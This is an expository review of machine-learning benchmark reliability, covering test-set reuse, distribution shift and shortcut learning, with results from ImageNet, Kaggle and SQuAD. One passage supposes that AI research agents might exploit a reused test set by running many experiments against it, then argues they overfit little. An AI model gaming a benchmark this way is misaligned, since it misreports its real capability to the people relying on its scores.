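Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and matched the mix of keywords within each class. Two of the researchers, both graduate students, did the labelling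 that CIFAR-10's creators had paid students to do. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 pictures uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check them under nearly the same instructions.

They then ran published models on the old and the new sets. Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and roughly 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table gives some of the results.

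| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 30 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
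| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

The drops are large. When models were allowed five guesses per picture, the best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the rise in a model's error into three parts. Let $\hat{R}_{old}$ and $\hat{R}_{new}$ be its errors on the two test sets, and $R_{old}$ and $R_{new}$ its expected errors on the distributions behind them. Then

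$$\hat{R}_{new}-\hat{R}_{old} = \underbrace{(R_{old}-\hat{R}_{old})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(R_{new}-R_{old})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(\hat{R}_{new}-R_{new})}_{\text{sampling gap}}$$

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which the old test set overstates the model's accuracy. The distribution gap is the drop in accuracy that occurs if the new pictures are harder in general, and the sampling gap is the difference due to chance in which new pictures were drawn. The sampling gap accounts for at most about one point, since the new sets are large and the models were developed without them. We can't tell the other two gaps apart using a single model's results.

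Comparing many models does help. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so adaptivity should have inflated their scores more. On new pictures they should then lose more than early models, and an extra point on the old test should be worth less than a point on the new one. The opposite happened. Straight lines fit the results well:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } a_{new} = 1.69\,a_{old} - 72.7 \qquad \text{ImageNet: } a_{new} = 1.11\,a_{old} - 20.2$$

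where $a$ is accuracy in per cent. One extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test was worth about 1.7 points on the new one, and one extra point on ImageNet about 1.1. The ranking hardly changed on either benchmark. CIFAR-10 is also cheaper to experiment with, so researchers had probably tuned on it more, yet its best model lost only 3 points.

A slope above 1 is weaker evidence than it first appears, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. When pictures get harder, a model at 98% tends to lose fewer points than a model at 86%. Recht and colleagues also compared the models on a *probit* scale, which converts each accuracy into a position on a bell curve and so stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the four CIFAR-10 models in the table all lose nearly the same amount, between 0.44 and 0.48, as they would if every picture had become harder to the same degree. On ImageNet, PNASNet loses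 0.36 and AlexNet 0.31. For PNASNet, the difference amounts to about 1.5 points of accuracy. Even if adaptivity caused all of it, that would explain only a small part of PNASNet's 10.7-point drop.

The new pictures were probably harder. For each picture, Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed the intended object. They then drew three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures. Models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test set when average agreement was 93%, 3.2 points lower when it was 85%, and 11.8 points lower when it was 73%. The way pictures are selected can therefore change accuracy by about 14 points without any adaptivity.

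This experiment doesn't fully explain the drop. The workers agreed on the original pictures 71% of the time, so the set in the table, with 73% agreement, should have been about as hard. Something else must have differed, and Recht and colleagues suspect small variations in how people label pictures.

They also concede that their results cannot rule out adaptivity that lowers every model's score by the same amount. This loss would leave the ranking and the slopes unchanged. Detecting it would require test pictures drawn at random from the original collection and kept hidden for years, and they knew of no such set for either benchmark. But a constant loss would be an odd result of competition, since it would have to affect AlexNet as much as models that developers tuned on the same pictures for years afterwards.

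### Evidence from Kaggle competitions

Kaggle divides each competition's test set into a public part and a private part, usually at random, which CIFAR-10 and ImageNet did not do. Participants see their scores only on the public part. When the split is random, a gap between the two scores can't come from a change of distribution. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

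The study's most detailed analysis covered 34 competitions scored by accuracy. If participants had mainly fitted the public items, public scores would have kept rising while private scores levelled off. In all but one competition, the two rose together. The exception was a contest whose organisers confirmed that they had not used a simple random split. In most competitions, the average gap between public and private accuracy was below 2 percentage points and was as often negative as positive, as expected by chance. Five competitions had larger gaps. One was the contest without a simple random split, and the others had very small test sets, such as 90 public items or recordings from seven people.

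On closer inspection, Roelofs and colleagues did find mild overfitting. Among the top 10% of submissions to a contest on predicting insurance purchases, public accuracy exceeded private accuracy by about a point. They also calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as those observed. In the four largest contests, the gaps were most consistent with chance for each team's first submission and least consistent for the top 10% of submissions, as would be expected if teams had adapted their models to the public test set. But test sets with hundreds of thousands of items can reveal tiny effects, and the gaps were only about a point or less. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set that will be reused.

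An effect of that size can still decide who wins. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that in a 2014 contest on detecting the Higgs boson, one team led the public ranking but finished eighth on the private one. The team had said openly that it was "playing" the leaderboard by adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The top scores were so close that a small inflation was enough to shift a team by several places.

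*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding from the competitions with the largest differences between public and private scores that participants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. But choosing the largest gaps also selects for faulty splits and tiny test sets, which Roelofs and colleagues found among their own outliers, so these cases are weak evidence about typical competitions.

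A better reason for caution is that Kaggle's participants know hidden data will decide the prize, so they gain nothing in the end by overfitting the public part. A researcher who reports a record on ImageNet faces no such check and has more to gain from an inflated score. The rebuilt test sets complement the Kaggle evidence because they cover work done without a hidden final test. Results on other rebuilt benchmarks are similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports that Yadav and Bottou saw no overfitting on their new MNIST test set, and *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (John Miller, 2022) found none on a rebuilt version of SQuAD, a reading test.

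### Why is there so little overfitting?

The worst case arises only if each score leads developers to a very different model. Mania and colleagues found that real models are much alike. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs, counting how often both were right or both were wrong about a picture. The models agreed in this sense on 85% of the pictures, compared with the 62% expected of models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors. All 66 models were right about 27.8% of the pictures, and none was right about 4.7%.

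Reusing a test set causes less overfitting when the models are similar, because chance affects their scores in similar ways. If the test set happens to contain many pictures that suit one model, it raises the others' scores by almost the same amount. Choosing the best of a thousand nearly identical models therefore gives hardly more chance of a lucky score than testing one.

Mania and colleagues calculated how much similarity between models helps when the models are fixed in advance. With 50,000 pictures and accuracies of about 76%, the ordinary union bound allows 257,397 models before the margin of error exceeds one percentage point. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. It reaches 100 million under the stronger assumption that all models get a set of easy pictures right and make unrelated errors on the rest. This assumption is not exactly true, because real models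 also share errors on the hard pictures, but Mania and colleagues think this probably makes the estimate too low.

The result is more conditional when people choose models after seeing scores. It improves on $\sqrt{k/n}$ only if a small set of models resembles every model the developers might have built, including those they would have built if the scores had been different. Mania and colleagues could not fully check this condition because they could measure only models that somebody had built. Some of these came from an automatic search that used earlier results to choose later designs, and they too were very similar.

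Other explanations may contribute. If researchers react only to clear improvements, they behave like the Ladder. A test with many possible answers per question is also harder to exploit than one with yes-or-no questions. Recht and colleagues say that their own results give little reason to prefer one explanation to another, but the explanations lead to different predictions. If similarity between models protects benchmarks, a period of very varied designs would make scores unreliable sooner. If the protection comes from researchers ignoring small gains, it would fail once developers began to act on every tenth of a point.

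### Automatic tuning

Some software does optimise for gains as small as a tenth of a point. *Bayesian optimisation* is an automatic tuning method that builds a statistical model of which settings score well and uses it to choose which to try next. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), compared it with random search, which ignores earlier scores. They ran each method 100 times on each of 64 datasets, with 250 trials per run, and checked every trial on separate test data.

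Their design separates two effects. The best of 250 trials will tend to be a lucky one, even if the trials are random. Adaptivity adds to this, because the validation data should overstate performance more in later trials than in earlier ones. With Bayesian optimisation, this happened on 41 of 48 classification datasets but only 3 of 16 regression datasets. For the settings the method finally chose, the two effects together overstated accuracy by about 3 points on average.

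These results are compatible with those from Kaggle. The validation sets had at most 500 items, far below the 10,000 that Roelofs and colleagues recommend. For 250 models fixed in advance and 500 items, the union bound allows an error of 9.6 points, so an average error of 3 points is well within it. Larger validation sets reduced the error but did not remove the part due to adaptivity. On one dataset, with 100 validation items, Bayesian optimisation overstated its result 1.1 times as much as random search did, and with 5,000 items, 3.3 times as much. It still found better models than random search, so adaptivity inflated the scores without cancelling the real improvement, much as on the larger benchmarks.

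### How far do the findings reach?

In the ImageNet and Kaggle studies, models learned mainly from a training set the organisers supplied. The test labels could influence a model only through the scores its developers saw. Language models learn from text collected across the web, which may include the test questions. If a language model does worse on newly written questions than on the old ones, the result is much harder to interpret than it was for ImageNet. The cause may be this contamination, years of tuning against the old questions, or a difference in difficulty.

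Many language-model tests are also small. An extreme case is the private test set of the ARC Prize, a competition in solving abstract puzzles. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 tasks, and they acknowledged a risk of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). Even if 10,000 models had been fixed in advance, the margin of error with 100 tasks would be 25 points. The models were surely less varied than that calculation allows, but keeping a test set this small private is not enough to make it safe to reuse.

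Language-model benchmarks often report separate scores for many tasks, and readers weigh the tasks as they please. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that this extra detail weakens the Ladder's protection. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set still needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But if a leaderboard has to track the best result under every possible weighting, the test set must again grow with $\sqrt{k}$, which is much faster, even if the number of criteria grows only logarithmically. In deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks, feedback that reflected the separate criteria led to larger gaps between leaderboard and held-out scores, and to more false winners, meaning models that came first on the test set but not on held-out data. The attacks show that such leaderboards are vulnerable, but not whether ordinary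 development exploits the weakness, a question the paper itself raises.

AI agents that carry out machine learning research might exploit a reused test set, because they can run many experiments and use every score. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, consider how short a description of an agent's result can be. A description of $B$ bits can single out at most $2^B$ models, so the union bound needs to cover only those, however many experiments came before. If 100 bits are enough to specify a model, its score on 10,000 items has a margin of error of 6 points, even after a million trials. The description must not rely on knowledge of the test set, so its reader may know the field but nothing that researchers learned from the benchmark's scores. The agents' successful strategies appear to be simple enough for this argument to help explain why the agents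 overfit so little. The argument would not give the same assurance about an agent that succeeded through a long list of arbitrary adjustments, because describing them would take too many bits.

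## Do benchmark gains carry over to other data?

Even if years of competition have not inflated a score, it describes performance only on data like the test set. The degree to which a result holds on other data, tasks or settings is its *external validity*, which can differ between a benchmark's scores and its rankings of models. Scores usually fall when the data change. Rankings hold much more often, provided that the models learned from similar data and the new test comes from a similar source. They have poorly predicted how models rank on some sets of images collected for practical work, such as screening for eye disease.

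### Recognisable datasets

A classifier can often identify which dataset a picture came from. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained one on 1,000 pictures from each of 12 image datasets. It named the right dataset for 39% of new pictures, compared with 8% for guessing, although the creators of most of these datasets had aimed for as much variety as possible. The datasets differed in more than their subjects. When the researchers used only cars cropped from pictures in five of the datasets, a classifier still picked the right dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. For example, Caltech-101's cars tended to be shown from the side, and ImageNet's tended to be racing cars.

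To measure how such biases affect performance on other data, they trained models on six datasets to find the pictures that contain a car. The score was average precision, which is 100 if a model ranks every picture with a car above every picture without one. Models averaged 53.4 on their own dataset and 27.5 on the others. The model trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9 to 26.7, while the one trained on PASCAL VOC fell only from 35.2 to 32.6. A model trained to find people in ImageNet scored higher on the other datasets, averaging 33.9 compared with 20.7 on ImageNet, because two of them were very easy.

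Part of the loss came from the pictures without cars. A model has to tell cars from everything else, and each dataset contains only a small sample of such pictures. When Torralba and Efros kept each dataset's cars but pooled the car-free examples from all six, scores for locating cars fell by 16% to 20% on three of the datasets.

They remark that a drop like the one from 53.4 to 27.5 would turn the winner of the PASCAL competition into one of its worst entries. That comparison is between a model trained on other data and rivals trained on PASCAL itself. The study used one standard method for each task, so it provides evidence about how well a method performs on new data, but not about whether a better method stays better there.

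Larger datasets have not removed the biases. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* found that modern neural networks could identify which of three large datasets a picture came from with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. This need not harm a model, since the features that identify a dataset may be irrelevant to the task. But Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, found that models trained on ImageNet did much worse on a recreation of it made from web pictures selected by caption alone. They attribute the drop to how the pictures were selected. ImageNet's workers looked at each picture and could favour typical-looking examples, while a caption contains too little information about a picture's appearance to allow that.

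### Rankings on new image datasets

Testing whether rankings carry over requires many models and many datasets. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, took 16 neural networks with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8% and tried them on 12 other datasets, including pictures of food, birds, cars and textures. They used each network in three ways:

- They left the network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new tasks was 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.
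- They *fine-tuned* the network, which means that they went on training all of it on the new task. The correlation was 0.96.
- They trained the same design from scratch on the new task. The correlation was 0.55.

The last figure covers both small and large datasets, and the results for the two differed. The correlation was 0.29, which could be chance, on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training examples, and 0.86 on the larger ones. A design that did better on ImageNet was therefore reliably better elsewhere only when it had enough training data.

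The correlation of 0.99 came from networks that Kornblith and colleagues had all retrained with the same settings. When they used the versions that developers had published, the correlation was low and no longer statistically significant. The published networks differed in techniques such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but they changed accuracy on the new tasks about as much as replacing the worst network with the best. Since a leaderboard ranks models as published, it can be a much worse guide to performance on new tasks than 0.99 suggests. Fine-tuning the networks reduced this problem considerably.

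Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, changed the data more drastically. They built a dataset the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 pictures each, but made it as different as they could in other respects. They excluded ImageNet's classes and chose pictures by comparing web captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. A classifier could tell the two datasets apart with 97% accuracy.

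They then trained nine designs from scratch on the new pictures, from AlexNet to a 2022 network called ConvNeXt. They gave all nine the same tuning budget, fixed in advance, because they knew the ImageNet ranking and might otherwise have kept adjusting a design until it ranked where they expected. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies were lower, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but on both datasets the best design was right about one and a half times as often as AlexNet.

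Random labelling errors can lower models' scores without changing their ranking, which may be why the unchecked labels did so little harm. Suppose that 20% of the labels are wrong at random, and that a model's answer never matches a wrong label. Models that are right about 90% and 80% of the pictures then score 72% and 64%. Both scores are too low, but the order is correct. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the ImageNot result inspired theoretical work proving that noisy labels don't prevent reliable rankings. When annotators are unreliable, using only one label per item is even the best way to rank models. Mistakes that systematically favoured one kind of model could still make the ranking wrong.

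### Accuracy on the line

The rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets also lowered accuracies while leaving the rankings nearly unchanged. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, investigated how common this pattern is, using more than 3,000 models. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train many models on one dataset, varying the design, the settings, the length of training and the number of examples.
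2. Measure each model's accuracy on a held-out test set from the same source, and again on data from a shifted distribution.
3. Plot each model as a point, with the original accuracy on the horizontal axis and the new accuracy on the vertical axis, both on a probit scale.

If the shift made no difference, the points would lie on the diagonal. On many datasets they lie close to a different straight line, mostly below the diagonal:

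$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{new}) \approx m\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{old}) + c$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit conversion, and $m$ and $c$ are the slope and intercept of the line. The gap between the line and the diagonal shows how much performance drops on the new data. An upward slope means that models that do better on the original test tend to do better on the new data too, and the scatter around the line shows how many exceptions there are.

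Older theory gave no reason to expect that the model with the higher benchmark accuracy would also do better on new data. It bounds the difference between a model's accuracy on the benchmark and on the new data by a measure of the distance between the two distributions. If that distance allows a change of 20 points, a model with 90% accuracy on the benchmark could score anywhere from 70% to 100% on the new data, and a model with 85% could score anywhere from 65% to 100%, so either could score higher.

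The table shows some of the results. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the new accuracies that the line accounts for.

| Original data | Shifted data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with ImageNet pictures | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
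| Wildlife photos, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Methods as different as neural networks and nearest neighbours (which copies the label of the most similar training example) fell on the same line for CIFAR-10. Training for longer or on more examples from the original source moved a model along the line but not off it.

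The pattern did not hold for detecting tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The original ranking would have been nearly useless for choosing a model for the new hospital.

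Miller, Taori and colleagues give a simple mathematical account of when a line should appear. Two classes are round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. The shift moves the centres of the clouds closer together by a factor $\alpha$, widens the clouds by a factor $\gamma$, and pushes the centres in a random direction. For a classifier that draws a straight boundary between the clouds, the shift multiplies the probit accuracy by about $\alpha/\gamma$. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, a model at 97.7% falls to 91.9% and one at 84.1% falls to 75.8%. The random push hardly matters when $d$ is large, because a random direction in many dimensions is almost at right angles to the direction the classifier relies on. The error in the approximation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

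This account depends on the shift being unrelated to the differences between the models. The line can fail if somebody chooses the shift with the models in mind, or if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. An experiment with CIFAR-10 agrees with the second prediction. $R^2$ was only 0.44 when the researchers added ordinary random noise to the pictures, but 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the slope can even turn negative when the training data are noisy and have irrelevant features.

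Training on other data first can also move a model off the line. Networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line on the wildlife photos from networks trained on those photos alone. Two models with the same benchmark score can therefore perform differently on new data if one has also learned from other data. John Miller's 2022 thesis extends the work to more than 60 shifts. Because so many methods lose accuracy in the same regular way, he conjectures that the loss is a property of the datasets and that new algorithms alone are unlikely to remove it.

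### Reading questions from new sources

In SQuAD, a model reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a question by picking out words from the passage. The usual score, F1, measures how much those words overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) repeated the original procedure on new Wikipedia articles and three other kinds of text, with paid online workers writing the questions under nearly the same instructions. It then tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions.

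| Source of passages | Average drop, models | Average drop, people | Slope | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The slopes show that progress on SQuAD carried over. Each extra point on the original test corresponded to about 1.4 extra points on the Amazon reviews, though weaker models also had more room to improve there. Exceptions became more common the less the text resembled Wikipedia. XLNet, the top model on SQuAD, came fifth on the reviews, and it lost nearly 10 points on newspaper articles, far more than models with similar SQuAD scores.

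The absolute scores were much more misleading. XLNet and the human readers both scored 95.1 on SQuAD, but on the Amazon reviews XLNet scored 81.7, about ten points below the human score of 92.1. The human readers were the researchers, who had practised on 500 examples, so they are a demanding comparison, but their scores show that the new questions were answerable. The researchers also compared the answer types, sentence structure and reasoning required in each dataset, and found that none of these explained much of the drop. The gap on the reviews is a reason to distrust claims of human-level performance that rest on one source of text.

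Training on more varied text helped some models. The researchers also tested entries from a competition whose participants had trained on six question-answering datasets. The best of these entries beat every SQuAD model on the Reddit and Amazon questions, but many others showed little or no benefit, and all scored below the human readers.

### Images collected for practical tasks

In all the ImageNet comparisons so far, the new pictures came from the web. Many practical images do not. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, fine-tuned 19 networks on six datasets that experts had assembled for a particular purpose. Across the full range of networks, starting with AlexNet, better ImageNet models generally did better. Among those above 70% on ImageNet, the relationship almost disappeared:

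| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photos | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins under the microscope | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Every metric is on a scale from 0 to 100, so a slope of 0.01 means that a ten-point gain on ImageNet was associated with a gain of 0.1 points in recognising eye disease. Correlations from fewer than 19 networks are imprecise, but the slopes for four of the six tasks are too small to matter much in practice.

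A flat line can also mean that results on a task are close to the best achievable. This is probably the case for the satellite images, where every network above 60% on ImageNet reached at least 98.5%. Some other tasks still had room for improvement. On cassava leaves, the winner of a public competition reported 88.8% to 89.5% for three single networks and 91.3% for a combination. On eye disease, altered copies of the training pictures and additional data improved the results, though newer designs did not.

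These findings seem to contradict those of Kornblith and colleagues, who saw strong correlations over much the same range of ImageNet accuracies. Fang and colleagues reproduced the earlier result for CIFAR-10 with their own procedure, so differences in procedure probably don't explain the disagreement. They also found that it was not explained by the number of classes, the size of the training sets or the size of the networks. Fang and colleagues suspect that the results differ because all 12 of the earlier datasets came from the web. Visual resemblance to ImageNet is a poor guide to whether gains carry over, because ImageNet progress helped more with microscope images than with ordinary photographs of leaves.

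ImageNot does not settle the disagreement, since its pictures also came from the web. *LOVM (2023)*, a study of how to choose among models that connect pictures with text, suggests that the ImageNet ranking has limits even for models that learned from web data. It found that the order of models from best to worst changes between datasets, so a single ranking by ImageNet score cannot match them all.

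Later gains on ImageNet may also mean less than earlier ones. *Are we done with ImageNet? (2020)* compared models' accuracy on the original ImageNet labels with their accuracy on more careful labels for the same images. The two were strongly related among the weaker half of the models, but less strongly among the stronger half. Several models agreed with the careful labels more often than the original labels did. For models this accurate, a higher ImageNet score can partly reflect agreement with mistakes in the original labels.

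### Rewording questions for language models

Recent work on language models has often tested a milder change, varying how a question is presented but not the question itself. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine openly available models 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from the sentiment of film reviews to graduate-level science. They presented each question in 24 ways, varying the wording, worked examples, settings or added noise. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if it gave equivalent answers all 24 times.

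Accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On the film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave consistent answers to 81% to 94% of the questions. If a model with 96% accuracy made errors independently across the 24 presentations of each question, it would answer only $0.96^{24}$, or about 38%, of the questions correctly every time. Models that do very well on a task therefore seem to fail repeatedly on a few hard items, and rewording the other items makes little difference. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also cite Lunardi and colleagues, who found that paraphrasing often lowers scores but leaves rankings stable.

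The 2026 study concludes that very high performance suggests a model is ready for reliable use, but its evidence supports a narrower claim. A reworded film review is still the same review, whereas the Amazon passages on which XLNet lost 13 points were new text from a new source. A model can also be consistent by giving the same wrong answer each time. The benchmark score did not always show which model was more consistent. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two models from the same family were one point apart in accuracy, yet one was consistent on 78% of the questions and the other on 56%. The study included no closed models, so it provides no direct evidence about the strongest current systems.

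### What a preserved ranking establishes

Even if accuracy on a benchmark correlates strongly with accuracy on new data across many models, models with similar benchmark scores may not keep their order. Suppose models range evenly from 50% to 90% on a benchmark, and their accuracies on new data typically miss the fitted line by one point. $R^2$ will be above 0.99, but two models half a point apart on the benchmark could easily rank in the opposite order on the new data. Salaudeen and Hardt compared nine milestone network designs, most of them well separated in accuracy. When they trained the same designs on CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped.

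They also suggest that researchers would have made similar advances if they had competed on ImageNot instead of ImageNet. Their experiment supports part of this, since the designs that succeeded on ImageNet would also have looked like improvements on ImageNot. But other designs might have won, because researchers may have abandoned some that did badly on ImageNet but would have done well on ImageNot. Testing this would require training the rejected designs on ImageNot.

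Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores can't support claims about error rates on other image-classification problems, but that the ranking can support claims about progress. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence when the images are web pictures and the differences between models are large. A clinic choosing between recent networks to screen for eye disease would learn very little from the scores or the ranking, and would do better to compare a few candidates on its own images. A ranking that holds on two datasets doesn't show how the leading models get their answers. If boats appear on water in both datasets, a model may come first on both by recognising the water.

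## Can a model score well without learning the intended task?

A model can rank first on a benchmark by relying on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer there but is not part of the intended task. Its score is still a fair estimate of its expected error on similar data. An ordinary test set can't reveal the shortcut, because it works as well on the test examples as it did in training. Researchers have therefore built tests that change the data, but many of these leave the shortcuts in place, and some introduce new errors or difficulties.

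### How a shortcut wins a competition

Suppose a benchmark requires models to classify pictures as boats or cars, with equal numbers of each. In 90% of the pictures the background fits the object, with boats on water and cars on land. The other 10% show boats on trailers and cars on ferries. One model uses only the background. Another uses only the object's shape and is right 85% of the time, whatever the background.

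| Pictures | Background model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|
| Background fits the object | 100% | 85% |
| Background does not fit | 0% | 85% |
| Whole benchmark (90% fit) | 90% | 85% |
| New pictures (50% fit) | 50% | 85% |

In the new pictures, boats and cars are equally likely to appear on water, so the background model does no better than chance. It would still have won a competition on the benchmark. Testing on more benchmark pictures wouldn't change the winner, because the 5-point lead on 1,000 pictures already exceeds its margin of error of about 2.9 points. The background model would even be the better choice for a photo agency whose pictures resemble the benchmark's.

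Training favours the shortcut for the same reason. Suppose a single model can use both cues, and their errors are independent. In 13.5% of the pictures the background is right and the shape is wrong, and in 8.5% the reverse is true. The model scores highest if it follows the background whenever the cues disagree. This gives it an accuracy of 90%, so learning about shape would add nothing to its score. Real cues are rarely so all-or-nothing, and real models usually gain something from each, but training for accuracy does not in itself favour the cue that people had in mind.

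*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) gives two conditions for treating a benchmark score as a sign of broader generalisation: the model must not have trained on the benchmark's data, and it must have learned the intended concept. As an example of a failure to meet the second condition, it cites image classifiers that recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach.

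The consequences can be serious in medicine. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to find collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue. Such a model can score well on treated patients but miss undiagnosed ones.

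### Early evidence of shortcuts

Some of the clearest early evidence came from *natural language inference*. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. A model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than chance. But *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) recounts that Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues found such models beat chance by a wide margin. This can happen when people write hypotheses to match a given label. If they tend to use words such as "nobody" when asked for a contradiction, a model can predict the label from those words without seeing the premise.

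A hypothesis-only test shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a model given both sentences uses it. McCoy and colleagues, and Niven and Kao, studied the models themselves and found that apparently competent ones relied on rules of thumb about sentence structure and on misleading statistical cues. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* applies the hypothesis-only idea to a widely used collection of fake news, for example by trying to classify articles from their metadata alone, and the benchmark needs scrutiny if such a simple experiment succeeds.

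Geirhos and colleagues (2020) named the general problem *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on decision rules that succeed on benchmark data but fail under distribution shift. D'Amour and colleagues (2022) described a related problem, *underspecification*, in which a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently under stress tests. These models may differ only in the random seed used in training.

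In the boat example, suppose the shape model also scores 90% on the benchmark. Developers then can't use the benchmark scores to choose between the two models, even though one scores 50% on the new pictures and the other 90%. If chance decides which of the two a training run produces, stress-testing the model from one run is weak evidence about the model from the next, even when the code and data are identical. Developers would have to test the particular model they intend to use.

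### When does a drop in accuracy reveal a shortcut?

Accuracy can fall on new data for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. If the new boat pictures were blurred, the shape model would get worse too. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a study of systems that detect fake speech, separates a general shift in the data, which harms any model, from a shortcut failure, which harms only models that depend on the cue. Telling them apart requires changing only the suspected cue, for example by cutting each boat out of its picture and pasting it onto a road.

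A change in how common each answer is can also lower accuracy. Suppose a detector correctly labels 99% of fake stories and 80% of genuine ones. If 90% of the test stories are fake, its accuracy is 97.1%. If only 10% are fake, its accuracy is 81.9%, even though it recognises each kind of story as well as before. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* includes an analysis that separates this effect from a loss of ability to tell the classes apart.

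### DomainBed

Researchers in *domain generalisation* try to train models that ignore features peculiar to one source of data. A typical dataset shows the same kinds of object in several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a model on all but one of the domains and test it on the remaining one. A feature that predicts the answer only in photographs should then help the model very little.

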